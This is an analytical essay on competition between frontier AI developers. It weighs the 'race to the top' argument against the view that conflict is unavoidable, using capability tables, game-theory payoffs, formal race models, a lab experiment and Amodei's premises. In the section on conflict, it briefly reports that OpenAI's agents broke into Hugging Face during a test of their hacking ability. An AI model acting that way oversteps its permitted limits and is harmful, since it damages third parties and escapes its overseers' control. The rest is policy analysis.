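# Race to the top or unavoidable conflict: two views of competition between frontier AI developers

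## The competition between frontier developers and the terms of the dispute

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 there are perhaps ten of them, in the United States and China. They compete for customers, money and researchers, and to be first to build systems that outdo people at most intellectual work. The heads of several say publicly that this competition makes the technology more dangerous, because a company that stops to test and secure a model may lose ground to one that doesn't.

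One of the two broad views of this competition is that a developer can turn it toward safety, because if a careful practice wins the developer staff, customers and public trust, rivals will copy the practice to keep up. Dario Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Anthropic, the company he runs, is its chief advocate.

The opposing view is that racing or open conflict is unavoidable, because each developer, and each government behind it, has too much to gain from being first and too little reason to trust the others. On this view, a careful company can affect who is ahead but can't prevent the race or conflict.

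### The developers and how close they are

Counts of the frontier developers differ. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, sees a "two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) adds Google and counts three big American labs. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations also referred to three. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* includes Elon Musk's xAI. Meta and four Chinese companies are not far behind.

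The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one capability score. The table lists one recent model from each of nine developers, with scores from mid-2026.

| Developer | Model and release | Score | Rough lag behind the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, April | 161.3 | none |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, June | 161.0 | under 1 month |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February | 155.1 | 3–5 months |
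| Meta | Muse Spark, April | 154.6 | 3–6 months |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.7-Max, May | 153.2 | 4–7 months |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2, June | 152.7 | 4–7 months |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6, April | 151.4 | 5–8 months |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April | 149.7 | 6–10 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta, April | 148.9 | 6–11 months |

The figures in the last column are rough calculations. The longer figure in each range is based on Epoch AI's finding that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. The shorter one is based on Epoch AI's comparison of closed models with open-weight models (those that anyone can download). Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been 8 points and four months behind, which implies about 2 points a month. Release timing also distorts the comparison. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in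 February, it was within a point of the best models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released two weeks before.

Leads at the very top have become short. GPT-4 held first place on the index for about a year from March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Parekh reports that by late November 2026 the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI both scored about 174. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic overtook Google on a different index that same month.

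Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* says the gap may now be widening to nine months as the United States tightens access to chips. These figures date models by public release, which probably understates the Chinese lag. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers a personal estimate that adds two months to the American lead for this reason.

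Amodei says in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the American companies are usually at most a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. These figures fit the measurements, and they mean that a safety measure that takes three months could use up a company's whole lead over its nearest rival.

### What the developers compete for

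Revenue is the easiest prize to measure. Parekh puts Anthropic's annual run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $81 billion and OpenAI's at close to $70 billion. Anthropic has promised about $895 billion to suppliers of computing power, and OpenAI about $750 billion. To raise that much, they need investors as well as customers. Anthropic's stock market listing in November brought in $81 billion, the largest on record according to WPXI. These commitments make a late product expensive. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released in 2026, 12 of them in the six weeks to 18 November.

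The companies also hire from the same small pool of researchers, who move between them. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off much of that autumn's public argument, had earlier worked on safety at OpenAI.

Being first is harder to define. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, names two finish lines. One is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person in every area. The other is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones in a loop that may speed itself up. If such a loop works, a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking, and would then be worth far more than the sales it brings in. Governments and some companies also see political value in being first. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the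 Chinese Communist Party because AI will soon be strong enough to alter the balance of power among nations. Yet, as International Business Times points out, no company has defined what winning would mean, so it is unclear when a leader could safely slow down.

### Safety frameworks and safety commitments

The large American developers have each published a safety framework, a company policy that lists dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the safeguards the company will apply once a model reaches a given threshold.

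In 2026, for example, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. Business Standard reports that OpenAI judged that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them across well-protected systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic handles similar capabilities by selling one underlying model in two forms. According to TecAdmin, Claude Fable 5.2 is the general version, while Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, is available only to organisations that Anthropic has verified.

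A safety commitment is any public promise by a developer to take or refrain from some action for the sake of safety. In November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Both are unilateral restraint, since neither depends on what rivals do. A conditional commitment binds only if rivals do something comparable, or lapses if they do not.

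Conditional and unconditional pledges each have an obvious weakness. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the critic's blog Tech Trenches, dismissed an earlier conditional pledge by Anthropic as one "that never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse. An unconditional pledge avoids that problem, but the company that makes it can fall behind its rivals. In its share prospectus, which the post quotes, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The post also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, so outsiders cannot confirm the delay. That objection is fair, applies to any promise of this sort, and matters for trust between rivals.

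### The collective action problem as a game

In a collective action problem, each party does what is best for itself and they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Business Standard describes competition between AI developers this way, saying that a slowdown may look rational if every major developer joins, but a single company will struggle to sustain one while it believes a rival is speeding up.

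Game theorists separate two versions of the problem, and they call for different remedies. Suppose that developers A and B each choose to slow down or to race. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first in each cell. In a prisoner's dilemma the results look like this:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed.

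An assurance game changes one thing. Each developer now likes slowing together better than racing alone:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A's best choice depends on what it expects of B. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B slowing. Slowing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Slowing is the better choice when *p* is above one half. If being left behind were worth 0 instead of 1, *p* would have to be above two thirds for slowing to be better. The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives 1 + 2*p* for slowing and 2 + 2*p* for racing, so racing is worth one point more whatever the value of *p*.

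In an assurance game, it may be enough to let each side check on the other. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff, could do this checking. In a prisoner's dilemma, checking is not enough by itself, and someone has to change the payoffs. A law could do this by penalizing racing, and customers and recruits could do it by rewarding the slower developer. In the first table, any reward worth more than one point makes slowing the better choice. Proponents of the race to the top are in effect claiming that such rewards exist and are large enough.

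Whether the developers prefer racing alone or slowing together determines which of the two games they are in. A company has reason to prefer slowing together if it thinks a system built in a hurry could kill everyone, including its own staff, but not if it mainly fears coming second. Public statements can't show which game it is, because players in either would say they want mutual restraint and would race while they doubted the others. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed a slower pace in September 2026, and their companies went on launching products in October, which fits either game. The tables also simplify the contest. It has more than two players, and they choose repeatedly and partly in secret.

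### Where the two phrases come from

"Race to the bottom" began as a complaint about American company law. States earn fees and taxes from companies that incorporate in them, and from the late nineteenth century several loosened their rules to attract more. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in the Supreme Court case *Liggett v. Lee* in 1933, called this a race "not of diligence but of laxity". The law professor William Cary revived the charge in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974), writing of a "race for the bottom" led by Delaware.

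Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that the competition could instead improve the law. Investors pay less for shares in a company whose home state lets managers cheat them, so managers who need capital should choose states with sound law, and states should improve their laws to attract them. Legal scholars came to call this the race to the top. David Vogel made a related argument about countries in *Trading Up* (1995). Carmakers that wanted to sell in California had to meet its strict emission rules, and once they had done so, they had less reason to resist the same rules elsewhere.

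In 2019, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, treated under-investment in safety as a collective action problem between AI companies. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first safety framework and said that wide adoption of such policies might create a "race to the top". Amodei has since said that he does not use the phrase to mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

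In the older debate, governments compete for companies, while in AI, companies compete for employees, customers and investors. But the point on which Cary and Winter disagreed carries over. Winter's argument depended on investors who could see the quality of a state's law and cared about it. The AI version depends on people who can see how careful a developer is and will act on what they see.

### Two meanings of "conflict"

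People who say that conflict between developers is unavoidable may mean either of two things. One is commercial racing that lowers safety through shorter tests, earlier releases and delayed safeguards, which can happen even if no developer wishes a rival harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses this sense when it defines "competitive dynamics" as an AI race that increases the risk of developers releasing unsafe and error-prone systems.

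The other meaning is hostile action, such as sabotage, stealing a rival's secrets, or copying the files that make up a trained model. Distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's, falls between the two meanings. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports Anthropic's complaint that Chinese rivals are closing the gap by distilling without permission. ChinaTalk describes one campaign by Alibaba, in September 2026, as involving 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

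The mistrust is mutual. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* cites a widely shared Chinese post, purportedly by a DeepSeek engineer, that likened Anthropic having a superintelligent AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

Conflict between developers can mean commercial racing, or it can mean deliberate attacks such as theft and sabotage. The distinction matters because a person can think racing very hard to avoid and still think theft and sabotage preventable. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fits neither meaning. OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test of their hacking ability, and OpenAI had not set out to attack anyone.

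### Optimism, pessimism and inevitability

People also disagree about how much one developer's choices affect the chance that the industry ends up racing at the expense of safety. Optimists about incentives think that whether a given developer holds back makes a large difference. Pessimists think that racing is likely either way and the difference is small. The inevitability view, which its critics call fatalism, is that there is no difference.

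Pessimists and people who think a disastrous race is inevitable can make almost the same forecast but reach different conclusions about what to do. A pessimist who thinks restraint would lower the chance of such a race from 90 per cent to 88 may well consider that reduction worth a great deal of money and effort. Someone who holds the inevitability view thinks restraint would not lower the chance at all.

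A person can be optimistic about one question and not about another. Amodei is optimistic about safety practices because he holds that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He is not optimistic about stopping development, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. The Hindustan Times article is pessimistic about agreements between companies and between countries, though it notes that bitter rivals have united against common threats before.

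Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025, over three rounds in which the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The panel gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if organisations and governments carried on as before. If they adopted practical countermeasures, the panel still put five risks above 10 per cent, but competitive dynamics was not one of them. These figures are averages of opinion, but they suggest that the panel as a whole thought the danger could be reduced. The second scenario assumes that organisations and governments would adopt the countermeasures, which pessimists doubt.

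## Why competition can lower safety: formal models and an experiment

A developer that would like everyone to slow down still has to guess whether its rivals will. In the harsher version of the assurance game above, each developer gets 4 if both slow down, 2 if both race, 3 if it races alone and 0 if it slows alone. Slowing is then the better choice only if the rival's probability of slowing is above two thirds.

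Now suppose racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the first company to arrive takes most of the market. If the rival slows with probability *p*, racing is worth 2 + 3*p* and slowing is worth 4*p*. Slowing is better only if *p* is greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, and the developer races even if it is certain that its rival will slow down.

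So the dispute depends above all on how much developers would gain by winning alone. If they would rather slow down together than win alone, it depends on how much each developer would lose by being left behind and how much it trusts the others.

Having more rivals makes that trust harder to establish. Suppose a developer has nine rivals, any one of which could leave it behind by racing. If they decide independently, each must be about 96 per cent likely to slow down for there to be a two-thirds chance that all nine do. In *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a race among many teams, a larger group is also more likely to include at least one team that always cuts corners, and that team wins. Independence is a pessimistic assumption, though, since real developers watch one another and may slow down because others have.

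All these payoffs are invented. Economists and AI researchers have tried to derive them from assumptions about how a race works.

### A race with one winner

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

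A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, *µ*, determines how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping all precautions raises a team's score by only 1, so when *µ* is large, most gaps between teams are too wide to close that way.

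Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. They all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it also runs an extra risk of *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop trimming where the gain equals the cost:

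*s* = *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if *µ* is at least *en*.

This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses safety *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a limit of 1, so less capable teams take more risk. If all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's choice of safety depends on its margin *Δ* over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety *Δ* below the leader's level *s*. It would then succeed with probability *s* − *Δ*, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. These are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, which is therefore the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

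Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. With no information, *µ*/(*en*) is 1, so both teams are fully safe and the risk of disaster is zero. If each team knows its own capability, averaging over all possible winners gives

(*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ / ((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) = 4/12, or one third.

If capabilities are public, the risk is

(*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + 1 = 1/12 − 2/3 + 1 = 5/12.

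The same formulas give the other rows of this table, each of which changes one thing about the example.

| Risk of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity halved to 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Skill matters more (*µ* = 4) | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

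Less enmity and fewer teams make the race safer in this model. The effect of information is less expected. A team that doesn't know how capable it is has to choose one safety level for every case. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety, but it rarely wins unless the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind, however capable they both are.

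Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that public information can be safer than private information if skill and enmity are both low. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team.

Today's frontier developers are closest to the public case, since outsiders rank their released models within days. In mid-2026 the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level. Taken literally, the formal model predicts that a developer with such a small lead would take almost no precautions. Yet both companies delayed work on new models that year for safety reasons, so something the formal model leaves out seems to be keeping safety from falling that low. It could be customers, staff, the law, or the race's many stages.

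The model has none of these. It has one race, one winner and one decision per team, and each unit of safety always lowers a team's score by one unit. Nobody knows *µ* or *e* for a real company, so the percentages illustrate a mechanism and can't be used as forecasts.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries that choose between safety and racing, and allows for catastrophe to be much worse than losing to a rival. Whether a race is the only stable outcome then depends on the capability gap, the risk of catastrophe, the winner's advantage and how uncertain the technology is.

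### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from the general form of the threshold calculation. Let *a* be the value of cooperating together, *b* of cooperating alone, *c* of defecting alone and *d* of defecting together. To cooperate here means to keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and companies that do so can go on competing in everything else. Cooperating is the better choice when

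*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each letter corresponds to a condition that makes cooperation likelier:

- High trust: each company is more confident that the other will cooperate (*p* is higher).
- Shared upside: mutual cooperation is worth more (*a* is higher).
- Low exposure: a company loses less if it cooperates and the other doesn't (*b* is higher).
- Low advantage: a company gains less by exploiting the other's cooperation (*c* is lower).
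- Shared downside: mutual defection is worse for both (*d* is lower).

In the example at the start of this section, with *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the direction that favors slowing lowers the required probability from two thirds to one half. But in the version where racing alone pays 5, making mutual racing worse doesn't help unless it becomes worse than being left behind. Otherwise, someone has to raise the value of slowing together or reduce the value of racing alone.

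Customers, courts and regulators can do that. If customers pay more for safe products, *a* and *b* rise. If courts make a company pay for the harm it causes, *c* falls. Askell and colleagues think these pressures explain why drug companies, which also profit from releasing products early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They expect the pressures to be weaker in AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

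Repetition also helps prevent racing. Suppose a developer gets 5 points for racing alone, 4 if neither races, and 2 if both do. In a single round, both would race. But suppose they play many rounds, and each will race in every later round once it sees the other race. Racing first then gains a developer one point now and loses it two points in every later round, so it is worse off on average if the chance of another round is above one third.

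That result holds only if later rounds still matter. If one developer could pull far ahead in a few months through recursive self-improvement, the loser might have no chance to retaliate. Askell and colleagues likewise say that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a game played only once.

They also assume that being first is quite valuable, and describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. In some industries, companies that enter late do better because they copy the pioneer and avoid its mistakes. The division into cooperating and defecting is also crude, since a company may invest somewhat too little in safety or fall short unintentionally, and its rivals may not be able to tell whether it has kept its word. The five conditions are useful as a list of what to look for in the AI industry, but they don't include numerical values.

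### Two firms that watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government forcing them to. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after several AI company heads called for pacing in September 2026.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than racing. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time, and the risk at each moment stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. A firm that pauses while above the threshold remains in danger until the threshold catches up.

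A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but if both advance equally, both earn more. When both race, profits grow at rate *γ*. When both pace, following the threshold upward, profits grow at only *gγ*, where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of racing speed, but there is no danger. If both firms start at the threshold, they do better by pacing forever than by racing forever when the effective hazard, a single figure for the danger of racing, is above (1 − *g*)*γ*. For example, if racing makes profits grow by 10 per cent a year and safety advances at half the racing speed, pacing is better when the effective hazard is above 5 per cent a year.

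When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and firms that are tied can't sustain pacing. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing isn't. In between, both are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. A later section examines what this middle range means for the claim that a race is inevitable.

Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms favour pacing. But if the danger rises linearly with the gap, racing can be an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

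Fudenberg and Koh then let a firm in their model hide new capabilities until it deploys them. The longer the lag between development and deployment, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival reacts, and the harder pacing is to sustain. This matters in practice because, by one estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic take months to release a finished model.

This looks like the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found, but the two models differ in what firms can do with the information. In the 2013 model each team chooses once, so learning that a rival is close only gives the leader a reason to cut corners. In the 2026 model firms can respond when a rival speeds up, so a firm gains little by cheating if its rival sees it at once. Openness about capabilities is therefore more likely to help when developers can react to what they learn and already have reason to fear a disaster.

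Both firms in the model know how great the danger is, but real developers disagree about it, and one that thinks the danger is low has a reason to race even if a more worried rival would be willing to pace. The model also counts only lost profits, and pacing is easier to sustain if a company's leaders care about the people a disaster would harm. Safety in the model advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so neither can make the race safer by funding more research. Because the model has only two firms, it can't show whether ten could sustain the same mutual restraint.

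### More competitors and less money for safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race in which each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. They find that when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

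There is also a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit from building the technology. When there are more firms than this, they race even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Askell and colleagues had described how this could happen. A company may think its own system would be worse than no system at all, but build it anyway if it thinks a rival's would be even worse.

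Giving every firm more resources, such as chips, always makes the technology arrive sooner. Whether it also makes the technology safer or more dangerous depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical number. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer could each help in some circumstances.

The fragmentation result assumes that total resources are fixed, which fits the breakup of an existing company better than the arrival of a new one with its own investors and data centres. The industry has been growing in both money and chips, so the number of developers alone isn't enough to predict how much they will spend on safety.

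### How much of the speed is due to the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), models AI developers during a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer has its own computing power, and a new entrant adds to the total. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, while 5 per cent goes to safety research and the rest to customers.

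Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent probability of winning, compared with one third if all three are level. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all of them have at stake. Slower progress gives safety research more time, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems.

Gan compares racing with a common rule, a single research share that binds every developer and maximises their joint payoff.

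| Scenario | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three choosing separately, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
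| Three under a common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

To explain the difference, Gan asks how much another month of delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over the takeoff, before a developer accepted it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough, because that is all the developers lose by waiting a month. A racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3 per cent. Of that, 0.25 covers the loss from waiting. Another 0.5 is needed because the developer counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds and ignores the rest, which falls on its two rivals. The remaining 7.5 reflects the better chance at the prize that the developer would give up by waiting.

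Competition for the prize and indifference to the shared danger make each other worse, so the share of the risk due to each depends on which is removed first. Removing the prize for speed while developers still ignore the danger to others lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 12, which is 91 per cent of the improvement a common rule would bring. If developers first start counting all the danger their own research adds, the chance drops to 33 per cent, and removing the prize then accounts for only 39 per cent of the total improvement. The average of the two orders is 65 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, these three shares are 69, 20 and 44 per cent.

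A developer that holds back alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research to the level the rule would set, the other two slow from 50 per cent to 35, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the rule achieves. Unilateral restraint helps in this model, which counts against the inevitability view, but most of the danger remains.

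Extra safety research has a similar drawback, because racing developers use part of the added safety to go faster. When Gan makes every developer spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, racing developers raise their capability research to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 per cent. Publishing every capability finding immediately would slow them as much as a common rule, because no one could get ahead. Gan treats that as an ideal case because real companies publish late and keep some research private.

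The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose the 50 per cent share. That calibration fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months. It also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because developers would then race at least that hard even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but not for a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier.

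The low penalty for waiting is also a major reason the common rule nearly halts research. Developers lose only 3 per cent a year by waiting, and the model leaves out the revenue they would give up and what customers would gain from better systems. If these were included, the best common rule would probably allow more research. The direction of the result is more credible than the figure of 69 months.

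### Pairs of people in an experimental race

These models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people do by having pairs of participants play a race game for money. The main analysis covers 338 people. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

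A player who won or tied might suffer a setback. The risk rose with how often that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. In the 60 per cent treatment, for example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time ran a 30 per cent risk.

The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their willingness to take risks, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices.

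The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to match their opponent's previous choice. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 80 to 90 per cent higher, depending on the statistical model, which is enough to turn a 50 per cent chance into roughly 65 per cent. This effect was strong in every version of the analysis (p = 0.001 and 0.002 in the two fullest). Players were also more likely to switch to Safe after the opponent had played Safe.

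The evidence is weaker for the finding in the title, that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lag raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. But this effect was barely significant in one model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). The estimates are slightly reversed among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, with those ahead a little more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment should test the effect of falling behind before anyone relies on it.

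Winners also chose Unsafe more often on average than losers did, as expected in a game where Unsafe moves a player forward faster. A simple comparison of winners with losers would therefore give the opposite impression from the title.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. When risk is low, players who always choose Unsafe do best. When risk is intermediate, the best strategy is to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and when risk is highest, it is to start with Safe and then copy. The model roughly reproduces how often people chose Unsafe in each treatment, but it fits best when it includes a lot of random behaviour.

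The experiment is better evidence about people under competitive pressure than about companies. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while a disaster caused by one AI developer could hurt its rivals and everyone else. Each player had one opponent and could see every move, but real developers can't see everything their rivals do. No customers or recruits rewarded players for being careful, so the experiment can't show whether such rewards would change the outcome.

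## The race-to-the-top argument, premise by premise

Amodei's argument depends on the rewards for careful players that the experiment left out. He accepts that commercial competition pushes developers toward carelessness. He claims that a careful developer can create a second pressure in the opposite direction, strong enough to justify joining the race. The argument has six premises:

1. Others will build powerful AI whether or not a careful developer does.
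2. How dangerous the technology becomes depends on how developers build it.
3. A developer can take more care than its rivals and still compete with them.
4. Care that outsiders can see helps a developer attract staff and customers, and improves its standing with the press and regulators.
5. Rivals then copy the careful developer's practices so as not to lose out.
6. The safety gained this way outweighs the extra speed that another strong competitor adds.

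Amodei doesn't number his premises, and he says far more about hiring and copying than about whether the safety gained outweighs the added speed.

A careful company can do good without winning, because "race to the top" doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In the November 2026 essay, Amodei says that the company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses "market-like forces" to bring the rest of the industry along. He said much the same in a 2024 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, where he explained that the strategy doesn't depend on "one particular good guy" and that it would be excellent news if other companies joined in.

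### Others will build powerful AI anyway

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. The money at stake is another reason to expect others to keep building it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026) quotes him calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain at all.

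The argument depends only on a modest version of this premise, that enough capable developers would carry on without Anthropic. It doesn't depend on the inevitability view, and Amodei's call for the industry to slow down suggests he doesn't hold that view. "Others will build it" also doesn't mean that they will build it just as fast. In Gan's model, when one of three developers holds back, the other two keep going but cut their research by almost a third.

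Critics who describe Anthropic's founders as moderate accelerationists say the premise was false when the founders first acted on it. Before leaving OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. The journalist Karen Hao reports that he wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand chips at once, when developers considered a few dozen large scale. Some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach, but Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible and not release the result immediately.

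According to Hao, no other company was then ready to spend on that scale. Google's leaders held back from training one giant model until OpenAI's ChatGPT alarmed them, and Chinese investors also waited for ChatGPT. If Hao is right, the founders' belief that somebody would soon do it helped make it true. One critic guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed.

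That figure is only a guess, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT after Anthropic's founders had left. But the history is a good reason not to treat the premise as obvious. The premise is much more plausible in 2026, when several companies are within months of the leader, than it was in 2020, partly because of the founders' own work.

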